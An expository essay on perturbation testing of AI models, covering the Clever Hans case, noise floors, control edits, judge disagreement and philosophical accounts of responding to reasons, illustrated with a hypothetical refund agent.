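# Testing whether AI outputs track reasons or follow fixed patterns

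## How a perturbation test works

A perturbation test shows what an answer depends on. The tester changes one thing in a system's input, runs the system again and compares the two outputs. Researchers apply such tests to AI systems because a correct answer is weak evidence of how the system reached it. The system may have used the facts that make the answer correct, or it may have followed a habit or responded to a surface feature that usually appears alongside those facts. Ordinary test questions cannot distinguish these possibilities because they all lead to the same answer on such questions.

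The best-known test of this kind was done on a horse named Hans. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten showed him to German audiences, and he seemed able to read, count, do sums and work out dates, tapping his answers with a hoof. In his book *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes asking Hans the same kinds of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. With numerals on cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the numeral, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men shared their numbers with each other first.

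Pfungst then looked for the signal by fitting Hans with large blinders and having the questioner stand either in or out of his sight. Hans answered 6% of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so their discomfort does not explain the failures. An earlier version of the test went wrong because the blinders von Osten had made were too small. In 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could be sure whether Hans had peeked over the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signal.

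The signal was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when Hans's taps reached the right number. Pfungst reports that a questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get answers, although retellings often describe the signal as a facial expression, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) does. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could give it on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. In about 26 more trials, Hans again responded to the head movement regardless of the correct answer.

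Machines can also rely on incidental cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a program that sorts photographs by what they show and found that it relied mainly on a source tag printed on some of them. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that roughly one fifth of the horse photographs had this watermark and that removing it makes the program fail. There is a similar concern about medical recordings. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites work on detecting dementia from speech which suggests that recording conditions can carry a strong predictive signal independent of the speech itself. *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing* (2017) attributes the error to evaluators, who credit a trained model with human-like reasoning before examining it carefully enough.

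### Models, prompts and agents

Most of the systems at issue today are language models, which are programs that take in text and compute a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build an answer. The starting text is called the prompt. Because the software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often.

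A tester can edit the prompt, the chain of thought partway through, the tool results, or the activations. The chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. An agent, which is a model with tools, can also output commands to look up an order or issue a refund, for example. Surrounding software carries out these commands and returns the results to the model as text. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text.

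### Relevant and irrelevant edits

An edit is relevant if it changes a consideration that should affect the answer, and irrelevant otherwise. The output can change or stay the same after either kind of edit, so there are four possible results.

| | Output changes | Output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant edit** | Sensitivity, if the change goes in the right direction | The system has missed something that should matter |
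| **Irrelevant edit** | The system depends on something that should not matter | Invariance |

A test needs both rows because a program that approves every refund request would pass every invariance test, since no change of name or wording alters its answer. A program that always gives the same answer can also score well on accuracy if that answer is right for most of the questions. *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing* notes that people who write questions about pictures rarely ask about things the picture does not show, so "yes" is usually the right answer to "Do you see a...?". Hans favored the number 3, so Pfungst discounted some of his few unaided successes.

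A program that decides refunds by tossing a coin, run once per version, will give different decisions for a broken item and an intact one in half of all pairs. In a quarter of all pairs, it will refund the broken item and refuse the intact one, as a sensible agent would. A tester who looked only at relevant edits and counted any change as a success would therefore score the program at 50%. Irrelevant edits reveal the fault, because the program also changes its answer on half of those, when the answer should stay the same.

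The test assumes that someone has already decided which considerations are relevant. This is easy in some cases, such as arithmetic, but in others it is most of what people disagree about, which is partly why philosophical accounts of responding to reasons exist. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to measure the effect of such edits, says explicitly that its method detects whether a model is sensitive to a patient's gender, but not whether it should be.

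### A worked example

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A tester takes one request, in which a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and makes two edited versions. The first says the lamp arrived intact, but the customer still asks for the money back. The second keeps the broken lamp and changes the customer's name. The tester runs each version 100 times, on two different agents.

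| Version of the request | Refunds by agent A | Refunds by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Item arrived broken | 80 | 80 |
| Item arrived intact | 30 | 79 |
| Item arrived broken, different name | 78 | 50 |

The original request alone doesn't distinguish these agents. Agent A's refund rate falls by 50 points when the lamp is intact, which removes the reason for the refund, and by 2 points when only the name changes. Agent B's rate barely changes with the state of the lamp but falls by 30 points under the other name. The comparison shows that the condition of the lamp makes a large difference to what agent A does, but agent A may still be a poor agent. If the shop's policy allows no refunds on intact goods, for example, 30 refunds per hundred requests is far too many.

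How much of each difference could be luck? The usual measure is the standard error of the difference, roughly the amount by which the difference would vary if the tester repeated the whole exercise. For two rates p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ independent runs, it is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

For agent A and the change of name, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.78 × 0.22/100), or about 0.058. A difference of 2 points with a standard error of 5.8 points is no evidence of any effect. The 50-point drop for the intact lamp has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the drop is about eight standard errors. Agent B's 30-point drop has a standard error of 6.4 points, so it is nearly five standard errors. Chance alone would very rarely produce differences that large.

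The small difference of 2 points is uncertain. Two standard errors either side of it gives a range of about −10 to +14 points, so 100 runs per version are too few to rule out that the new name lowers the refund rate by 10 points. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 3,200 runs of each version, and the result would still apply to only one lamp and one pair of names. A claim about refund requests in general needs many different requests, with the variation between requests included in the error, because rerunning a single request doesn't show how results vary from one request to another.

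### The noise floor

Many studies report a flip rate, which is easy to misread, instead of comparing two rates. They run each question once before and once after the edit and count how often the answer differs.

If a model grants a refund with probability 0.8, two runs of the same prompt will disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs, since either run can be the one that refuses. This is the noise floor, the flip rate when the unedited prompt is run again. A tester who changes the customer's name, runs each version once and finds a flip rate of 32% may have measured only this noise. The noise floor is 50% for a model that is evenly split and about 2% for one that grants refunds with probability 0.99.

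The tester has to measure the floor because it can't be calculated from the average refund rate. An agent that always refunds the same four out of five requests and never refunds the fifth also averages 0.8, but its floor is zero because it makes the same decision each time a request is repeated.

Even when the noise floor is known, a flip rate can miss a real effect. If the refund probability is p before the edit and q after it, two independent runs, one before and one after, differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). For agent A, this is 62% when the lamp is intact and 33% when the name changes, as one would hope. But when p = 0.5, the flip rate is 50% whatever q is. An agent that refunds half the time before the edit and every time after it therefore has a flip rate equal to its noise floor, although the edit doubled its refunds. Comparing the refund rates before and after the edit reveals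 this change. However, that comparison can miss an edit that raises the refund probability for some requests and lowers it for others by the same amount, because the average stays the same. It seems sensible to report both the flip rate and the refund rates, along with the direction of the changes.

Published work does not always include the reruns. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited standard question sets with changes such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, then tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models on them. They split the variation in correctness into two parts: differences between questions that a model reliably gets right or wrong, and differences between wordings of the same question. For some models the second part makes up as much as half of the total. However, they ran each prompt only once and say that a single run cannot separate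 the effect of wording from rerun noise, so they treat their figure as an upper bound. For example, if a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.8 under every wording, the wording has no effect, but the question still adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the variance that the method assigns to wording. This is less of a concern for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero.

Small samples also make small drops in accuracy hard to interpret. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) gave thirteen models grade-school word problems with distracting material added. They drew a new set of 56 questions for each experiment, assuming that differences in difficulty would average out. Several of the drops they report are 1.79 percentage points, equal to one question in 56, and should be given no weight. GPT-4o's accuracy fell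 by 62.5 percentage points when the prompt included long irrelevant documents, which is too large a drop for sample size to explain.

### Edits that change several things at once

That large drop is also hard to attribute to a single change. Chatziveroglou and colleagues filled up to 90% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) with encyclopedia pages, financial statements and news articles, and introduced them as context the model "may find useful" for the question. The drop could have come from the extra length, the irrelevant facts, or the suggestion that those facts might help. In another condition, the tested model wrote harmless extra details into each question. The printed example, about a woman who eats a three-egg omelet every day, ends with advice to consider her daily consumption and the total number of weeks, which hints at how to solve the problem.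 Because each model wrote its own additions, the edits also differed between models.

In the standard example, a tester checks whether a model's diagnoses depend on a patient's gender by swapping "he" for "she" and "male" for "female" throughout the case notes and counting the changed diagnoses. The swap also changes the wording of the prompt, including to words that are less common in that context, and may change what the model infers from the rest of the notes. Yang and colleagues connect this problem to the assumption that every way of making a given change leads to the same outcome, which epidemiologists call treatment variation irrelevance. A tester could state the gender in a header, change the pronouns, or do both. If the model's answer depends on which method the tester picks, there is no single "effect of gender" to measure.

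They tested this on 919 medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender matters clinically. On a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), swapping gender changed 14.9% of the answers. To see how many answers would change without a gender swap, they reworded one randomly chosen sentence in each question, leaving gender alone and changing about as much text as the swap had. That changed 14.1% of the answers, a difference well within chance. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small difference that their test counted as real. Most of the changes after the gender swap therefore had little to do with gender in either model, though in the larger one a few apparently did.

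The remedy is a control edit, which shares the incidental features of the first edit but lacks the one under study. One incidental feature is how much text the edit changes. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens they paraphrased in clinical notes from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one yes-or-no question about home care rose from 6% to 14%. A tester who compares a one-word change with a full rewrite will get a misleading answer, whichever of the two is the control.

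A perturbation test needs a control edit as well as reruns of the unedited prompt. An edit's effect can exceed the noise floor merely because the model reacts to any change of wording. Yang and colleagues re-examined MedPerturb, an earlier study which had reported that gender and writing style influence models' medical advice. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model they examined, the edit moved the answers more than rerunning the original prompt did. The edit also moved the answers more than a paraphrase of similar length in only 2 of those 14. Both involved expressive language, full of "very" and "really", on the smaller model.

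To check that a test this strict could detect an effect, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked each model whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases on one model and 96% on the other, far above the rate for the paraphrase control. They also raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, and found no dependable effect. A tester can add both checks to almost any study with little effort.

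They also found a bias that a flip rate barely detects. Given a short biography and asked whether its subject was a professor or a nurse, a 32-billion-parameter model changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. But changing a biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about half a unit. The model was usually so confident that a shift of this size did not change its answer. Probabilities are therefore a better measure than flip rates when the tester can see them, though many commercial models do not expose them. Predicting the direction of the shift in advance makes the test stronger.

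Null results also need careful interpretation. The re-analysis of MedPerturb used only 100 case descriptions, and a null result there means "no different from a paraphrase", which is a weaker claim than "no effect". Comparing how far the answers move can also miss a consistent shift in one direction, as the professor example shows.

Changing "the lamp arrived broken" to "the lamp arrived intact" in a message to the refund agent changes the lamp's condition but also removes the word "broken". A control edit keeps the word by saying that the outer box arrived broken and the lamp intact. An agent that reacts to the word will tend to grant the refund, and one that reacts to the lamp's condition will mostly refuse it.

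### Paraphrases that nobody checked

A paraphrase counts as an irrelevant edit only if it means the same as the original, and its writer, these days usually another language model, may have been careless. Yang and colleagues print two paraphrases of a patient's question about arm pain after sneezing. One changes "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense". The other, a much longer rewrite, changes the patient's closing question from whether to be worried to whether to "be worried or consider this urgent". That second change could well be a reason for a model to answer differently when deciding whether someone should visit a clinic. Yang and colleagues concede that paraphrases may sometimes change the meaning, and note that this would make the control change the answers too much and a real effect of gender harder to detect. In a study that uses paraphrases to show that a model is unstable, the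 same error would make the model look less stable than it is.

Testers should check that their edits preserve meaning and report how they checked. Romanou and colleagues counted an edit as preserving meaning if it left the correct answer unchanged and removed nothing needed to reach it. A language model then judged 100 examples for every pairing of question set and edit type. For the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted words, three expert annotators also labelled 35 examples per pairing. The edits kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. Checking in this way is much better than the usual practice of trusting the paraphrasing model. The criterion suits exam questions, which have an answer key, but would suit a moral dilemma or a triage decision less well, because the emphasis of a sentence may be part of what a reader should weigh. For cases like those, a tester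 could show each version to a different group of people, ask both groups to make the decision, and discard the pairs on which they disagree.

Using a language model to paraphrase a question may also make the question easier. Romanou and colleagues found that such paraphrases reduced accuracy less than typos did, and occasionally improved it. They suggest that models may cope well with rewording, or that the paraphrases may be written in smoother, more standard prose than the originals.

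### Judges that depend on their instructions

The test also needs a way to classify each output. This can be easy for a refund, since the tool log shows whether money moved. Most studies use another language model or a set of rules to classify outputs, because thousands are too many for people to read. The result then depends on how the model's instructions or the rules define each category. For example, if the agent offers store credit, that counts as a refund under a definition that includes any compensation, but not under one limited to returned payments.

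This effect can be surprisingly large. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examines experiments in which the prompt contains a hint about the answer and a judge decides whether the model's chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Chains of thought that do so count as faithful, meaning that they report what produced the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points. Young also measured agreement between classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 and was lowest for hints that appeal to the user's own opinion.

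The disagreements on those opinion hints were almost all in one direction. An automated pipeline labelled 883 cases faithful that a judge built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet labelled unfaithful, and the reverse happened in only 2 cases. The two methods also ranked the models differently. Qwen 3.5-27B came first under the pipeline and seventh under the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

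Young recommends reporting the range of results across several classifiers instead of a single figure, and it is hard to see a good argument against this. In a perturbation test, the judge's labels may also respond to the edit if the judge can read the edited request. For example, a judge might label the same vague reply a refusal when the lamp in the request is intact and a promise to pay when it is broken. The tester should hide the edit from the judge wherever the output makes sense without it, and compare a sample of the judge's labels with those of people who do not know which version they are looking at.

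### Origins in language processing

The method came to language models from earlier work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models did well on this task by using shortcuts in sentence structure. The simplest shortcut, word overlap, is to answer that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. This often works, but it fails on "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". The other two shortcuts accept any unbroken stretch of words from the first sentence, or any complete grammatical phrase within it. McCoy and colleagues built a test set full of cases where the shortcuts give the wrong answer and named it HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. Models trained on the standard dataset, including BERT, then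 state of the art, did very poorly on it.

HANS tested three specific suspicions. CheckList, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020, is a more general kit that borrows from software testing. It includes invariance tests, where an edit should leave the output unchanged, and directional tests, where an edit should change the output in a known way. These correspond to the two rows of the table of edits and outcomes. In the same year, Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets. Experts made small changes to existing test questions in ten datasets, usually altering the correct answer, so that a model relying on familiar wording would give the old answer to the new question. Models performed substantially worse on the edited questions.

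In all of this work, someone could write down the correct label after each edit, but a shop's decision about whether to refund an intact lamp has no correct label until someone has argued for what a refund should depend on.

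## What it means to respond to a reason

Someone can make the right decision about a refund for a reason unrelated to the goods. Suppose a human clerk handles the request about the broken lamp and pays because he thinks the customer is a friend of the manager. The lamp did arrive broken, which justifies the refund, but the clerk didn't read that part of the request. He got to the request that day only because strong coffee had put him in the mood for paperwork. The broken lamp is a reason to pay, the supposed friendship is the clerk's reason for paying, and the coffee is a mere cause.

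In philosophy, a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favor of an act, and a motivating reason is one in light of which a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes both from facts that only explain the act. For example, Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. He has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the fact that he believes in it explains the act. The motivating reason differs from the explanation because Othello is thinking about what Desdemona has supposedly done, not about his own beliefs.

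A normative reason can also fail to motivate anyone. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, describes jumping into a canal without noticing that it has frozen. The ice was a reason not to jump, but it couldn't motivate someone who didn't know about it. Similarly, a tester might edit a photograph of the lamp in a file that the refund agent never opens. The edit changes what the agent ought to do, given all the facts, but the agent can't respond to a change it hasn't seen.

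It is less obvious that software has motivating reasons at all. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a functional sense in which it does. In this sense, a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output, whether or not it is aware of anything. This makes the idea usable but broad. If the customer's name affects the decision, the name seems to qualify as one of the agent's reasons, just as a head movement would qualify as one of Hans's. In a language model, the clearest remaining example of a mere cause is the random draw that picks each token, and the noise floor measures the effect of that draw.

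### Fischer and Ravizza's account

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) give an influential account of responding to reasons. They ask how responsive to reasons a person must be to be morally responsible for an act. Their answer draws on a kind of thought experiment devised by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones is deciding whether to cheat in an exam. A neuroscientist named Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain and will use it to make him cheat if he shows any inclination not to. Jones decides to cheat for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Many philosophers hold Jones responsible even though he could not have done otherwise.

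Fischer (2010) concludes in *Precis of My Way* that responsibility depends on the mechanism that actually led to the act, meaning roughly the way the act came about. To test whether the mechanism responds to reasons, one holds it fixed, supposes that the person had good reasons to do something else, and asks whether the person would then have chosen differently. The case in which Black steps in doesn't count, because the chip produces that choice instead of Jones's own deliberation.

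A perturbation test has the same form, since the tester holds the model fixed and varies the considerations in the prompt. Frankfurt's example also suggests that the tester should examine the agent's decisions, not just their outcomes. Suppose the shop's payment software mistakenly pays every claim, whatever the agent decides. A tester who checks only the bank transfers will conclude that the lamp's condition makes no difference, even though the agent may have based its decisions on it. The opposite error can occur if the shop's software sends long requests to a different, cheaper model, because an edit that lengthens the request then changes the mechanism as well as the reasons.

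Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness into receptivity, the ability to recognize reasons, and reactivity, the ability to choose in accordance with the reasons one recognizes. Under what they call strong reasons-responsiveness, a person who had sufficient reason to do otherwise would recognize it, choose accordingly and act. They think this standard is too strict, because someone who cheats while knowing she shouldn't has failed to act on a sufficient reason, and people blame her for that failure.

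Weak reasons-responsiveness is too easy to satisfy, because it requires only one possible case in which the person would respond to a sufficient reason. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets this requirement because he would have refrained from stealing in one such case, although intuitively this isn't enough to make him responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. A refund agent would have the same problem if it refused to pay for an intact lamp priced at $40 but paid for the same lamp at $30 or $50. It would refuse once when it should, but nobody could say what it had understood.

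Their solution, moderate reasons-responsiveness, sets different standards for the two abilities. The mechanism must let the person recognize a range of reasons that form an understandable pattern, and some of these must be moral reasons. But it has to react to a sufficient reason in only one possible case, on the view that a mechanism able to react to one reason could react to others. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) disputes this view, arguing that psychopathy shows that receptivity divides into at least two systems, and that reactivity divides with it. It would be rash to assume that a language model able to react to one kind of reason can react to others. An agent might act reliably on what customers report but ignore the policy document, and only a test of both would reveal this.

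The account fits perturbation testing closely, but a test that records only the final action measures recognition and reaction together, so a failure could lie in either. An agent may write that the lamp is intact and that the policy forbids a refund, then issue the refund anyway. It has recognized the reason, at least in the functional sense, but failed to react to it. A tester can separate the two by asking the agent in one set of runs whether the policy allows a refund, and letting it act in another.

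Fischer and Ravizza were asking when a person deserves blame, so their standard also differs from the one a system must meet in use. An agent that refused only one in every fifty undeserving claims might react to reasons often enough for their account, provided its recognition of reasons was sound, but it would be too unreliable for a shop. How often a system must respond correctly depends on its use, and Fischer and Ravizza give no figure for this.

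Whether a system seems sensitive to a fact also depends on which alternative the tester chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a driver who sees a real barn and heads towards it, unaware that the countryside is full of barn fronts with nothing behind them. The philosopher Dustin Locke argues that the fact that it is a barn guides the driver, although most philosophers deny that he knows it is one. If the barn were replaced with an empty field, he would drive on, which looks like sensitivity to that fact, but he would still turn off for a false front, which looks like a lack of it. A report that a system is sensitive to a fact should therefore always state what the tester put in its place.

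### Cases that did not happen

How someone would behave in other cases may seem irrelevant to what explains this act. In *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance*, Jingbo Hu discusses an example from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. Frank shoots his enemy Furt out of revenge, but would not have fired if he had learned that Furt had five children who depended on him. Insensitive Frank shoots a similar enemy from a similar motive, and would have fired even after learning about five children. Neither enemy actually has children. The two shootings seem to have the same causes, so it is hard to see how Frank's readiness to respond to a reason that was absent could make him any more responsible than Insensitive Frank.

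Hu sharpens this into three claims that cannot all be true:

- Being responsive to reasons is essential to being responsible for an act.
- Responsiveness that a person never exercised is irrelevant to the causal explanation of the act.
- Whatever is irrelevant to the causal explanation of an act is irrelevant to responsibility for it.

The last claim is the natural explanation of why Black's chip doesn't excuse Jones. The middle claim is also somewhat plausible. If a fragile glass falls and doesn't break, its fragility doesn't seem to help explain why it is still whole.

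Fischer replies that the other cases matter only for describing the actual process. A glass that never breaks can still be fragile, and we describe its fragility by saying what would happen if someone dropped it. Hu notes that Fischer and Ravizza explicitly allow such properties to be part of what actually happened. Sartorio does not rely on the other cases at all. On her view, the absence of needy children is one of the causes of Frank's shooting but not of Insensitive Frank's. Hu thinks this view has a serious drawback. If absences are causes, then the absence of violent intruders is one of the causes of a person's quiet weekend at home, and there seems to be no principled way to exclude such causes.

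Hu's own reply uses David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. Frank would have dropped his belief that Furt should die if he had heard about the children, while Insensitive Frank's belief was fixed. If a belief is partly defined by how it responds to evidence, the two men were in different states, and each man's state was among the causes of his shooting. Saying that Frank was responsive to reasons therefore gives some information about what caused him to shoot. The argument depends on that premise about belief, and someone who rejects it will still think the two shootings had the same causes.

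Suppose an AI agent refunds a broken lamp on Monday, and on Tuesday a tester finds that it refuses refunds on intact ones. If nobody altered the model overnight, Tuesday's refusal is evidence about a disposition it already had on Monday. But the part of the model responsible for the refusal may have had no effect on Monday's decision. Imagine two programs that look up each request in a table of stored decisions. Both tables list "refund" for the broken lamp, but for the intact lamp one lists "refuse" and the other lists "refund". Both programs do exactly the same thing when they receive the request about the broken lamp. Testing them on the intact lamp reveals the difference between the tables, but that difference played no part in the decision about the broken lamp.

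### Stored answers

The philosopher Ned Block based a well-known argument on a table of this kind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine built to hold a typed conversation of limited length. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length in advance. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the way the current one has and types the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence of its own. Similarly, a table that listed the right decision for every edited request would pass a perturbation test, however many requests the tester prepared.

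One reply is that no such table could exist. There are 10¹⁵⁰ ways to fill a 50-word message from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Even if only one in 10⁵⁰ of these made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A model with 70 billion parameters can't store a separate answer for each, so it must use the same machinery for many different requests. Block accepted that his machine was physically impossible but argued that it only had to be conceivable, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. People testing real systems can still rely on the physical limit. Reuse also helps with the challenge of irrelevance, because a system that has to reuse its machinery is more likely to have handled Monday's request and Tuesday's in the same way.

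Compactness rules out answers that are wholly stored, but it does not rule out shortcuts, which are the bigger worry in practice. The word-overlap rule, for example, is far more compact than any understanding of grammar.

Novel cases help with both problems. A table completed last month can't contain an edit that the tester thought of this morning, unless someone had the same idea earlier, though a language model may well have trained on something close to it. Testers can also choose new cases at random from a defined population, such as the requests a shop receives in a year, and edit each one. If an agent would mishandle 1% or more of these edited requests, it has less than a 5% chance of handling 300 without a mistake. A run of 300 without a mistake is therefore good evidence that the error rate in that population is below 1%. This conclusion doesn't extend to kinds of requests the shop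 has never received.

Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends on how the system produces it, which suggests looking inside the system. That would quickly settle the matter for a lookup table, but it is much harder with a neural network. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) doubts that anyone will be able to read beliefs or desires from a model's internals in the foreseeable future. He cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes, which are small programs trained to detect a property from a network's activations. Probes meant to detect which statements a model treats as true failed to generalize even to negated sentences. Still, a tester who only wants to know whether the lamp's condition affected a decision needs much less information than a readout of the model's beliefs.

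Passing a finite test rules out any shortcut that would have given a different answer on at least one item. It also supports an estimate of how often the system goes wrong on cases like those sampled, but it doesn't prove that the system responds to reasons in every case.

### Whether a learned pattern can be a reason

A system can follow a statistical pattern and still respond to reasons, as an example from Baum and colleagues suggests. Herbert, a manager, would put a job applicant named April in his top three because of her grades, languages and experience. A hiring program leaves her out because it has detected that people with this combination of strengths tend to leave soon for better jobs. The program learned this pattern from data, and the pattern is also a good reason for an employer who wants someone to stay to pass her over.

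Baum and colleagues also describe a version in which the program marks April down because of her college, hobbies and postal code, which together act as a proxy for her race. The program follows a learned pattern in both versions, but they differ in whether what it follows is a reason for or against hiring her. The useful distinction is therefore between patterns that keep following the relevant considerations when an edit separates them from the features that usually accompany them, and patterns that follow those features instead.

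Fleig-Goldstein would not be satisfied with that. He argues that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being answerable to it. People who are committed to honesty sometimes lie, and they show their commitment by accepting criticism and trying to do better. A system can also conform without any commitment. As the sign of commitment, he proposes what he calls meta-reflection, the capacity to keep doing as well as one's resources allow by changing one's way of thinking when the limits on those resources change. One could cut the amount of text a refund agent may write and see whether it still uses some of it to check the lamp's condition. This is more demanding than swapping "broken" for "intact", but it is still a perturbation test, which varies the agent's constraints while keeping the reasons fixed.

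Sparrow and Flenady (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The Testimony Gap*. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting a claim means taking responsibility for it. The speaker commits to what follows from the claim and must be ready to defend it when asked why. Sparrow and Flenady add the widely held view that machines cannot be morally responsible for anything. They conclude that a machine cannot assert a claim, and that its output alone gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything.

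Brandom describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, much as one can from a light sensor. But the parrot is not committed to the claim that the thing is colored, or that it is not green. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks, and that they can be used as reasons only when a human being vouches for them and accepts the blame if they are wrong.

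The argument depends heavily on the premise about responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady also point out that ChatGPT can report how "red" relates to "colored" but can't stop at a red light. However, a self-driving car can, and a refund agent acts on its conclusions by moving money. That leaves their claim that nobody can hold the car or the agent to account. Fleig-Goldstein thinks a system with strong enough commitments could be accountable. Sparrow and Flenady explain the premise by arguing that machines lack the expressive faces and bodies that make talk of remorse and punishment meaningful. They acknowledge that this explanation is controversial, but add that their conclusion follows from any view on which machines are not moral agents.

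Perturbation tests remain mostly as useful even if a reliable response doesn't count as a response to a reason. Brandom grants that the parrot responds reliably to red things, and perturbation tests measure this kind of reliability. He objects to calling it a response to reasons. Sparrow and Flenady also give such tests a role. They say that a person who vouches for a machine usually needs some way to check that it works properly, and that a good record over time can be enough without a full explanation of how it works.

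### Tracking human reasons

The tracking condition, proposed in 2018 by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, avoids the question of whether a machine can have reasons. It requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" (quoted in Kozlovski 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*). "Moral reasons" is used loosely here to cover people's goals, plans and values as well as norms. To meet the condition, a system must pick out the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other and act on the result. The condition is part of an account of meaningful human control that grew out of debates about autonomous weapons and adapts Fischer and Ravizza's ideas to technology.

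The system must respond to people's reasons and needs none of its own. Kozlovski's example is a self-driving car whose passenger wants to be home in time for a football game. The car should take that into account, along with the passenger's wish to arrive alive and the traffic laws, even if the passenger wouldn't mind skipping a stop sign. It can do this without wanting anything. A machine that had its own aims and responded very well to the reasons they gave it would still fail the condition if it ignored the people concerned. A companion condition, tracing, keeps responsibility with people by requiring at least one human being who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own responsibility for its behavior.

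"System" also has a wide sense in this account that includes the people and institutions around the software. If an employee reviews every refund above $200, the shop's refund process as a whole may track the relevant reasons even when the model alone does not. A perturbation test run only on the model would then make the shop's treatment of its customers look worse than it is. It would still be the right test for someone deciding whether to drop the review.

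Kozlovski's main point is that reasons do not always single out one best act. Two job applicants may each be better in some respects, with neither better overall. A tester then has no correct answer to compare the output with. Adding a little to one applicant's experience may not settle the matter, so a system that keeps its choice after that edit has not necessarily missed anything. To measure sensitivity, testers should use edits large enough to decide the question.

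### Three ways to decide which reasons count

A tester can take the list of relevant considerations from the rules of the task. If the shop's policy is to refund only goods that arrive broken, the lamp's condition is relevant and the customer's name is not. Because the rules exist before the test, the tester can't adjust them to suit the results. But they cover only the cases their writers foresaw, and an agent can follow an unfair policy perfectly. Considerations also interact in ways a list doesn't capture. In another version of April's story, she went to Yale, which would normally count in her favor, but her mother bribed the university to admit her. Baum and colleagues call a fact like the bribe a disabler, because it cancels the force of another reason. In the shop, if the customer ordered a kettle, whether the lamp is intact no longer matters. The same edit can therefore be relevant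 in one request and irrelevant in another.

People handle such cases better because they can look at each pair of requests and judge whether the difference should matter, but they may be wrong. Herbert and the hiring program both have the information about the bribe. The program treats it as a sign of poor integrity, while Herbert, whom Baum and colleagues describe as a man of low moral character, sees a rich and well-connected family that would be an asset to the company. A tester who relied on Herbert's judgment would mark the program wrong. Using a panel of experts reduces the influence of one bad judge but not of a prejudice they all share, and people with different moral outlooks can disagree without either side being mistaken. Researchers also make this kind of judgment when they sort the features of an agent's situation into strategic and non-strategic ones.

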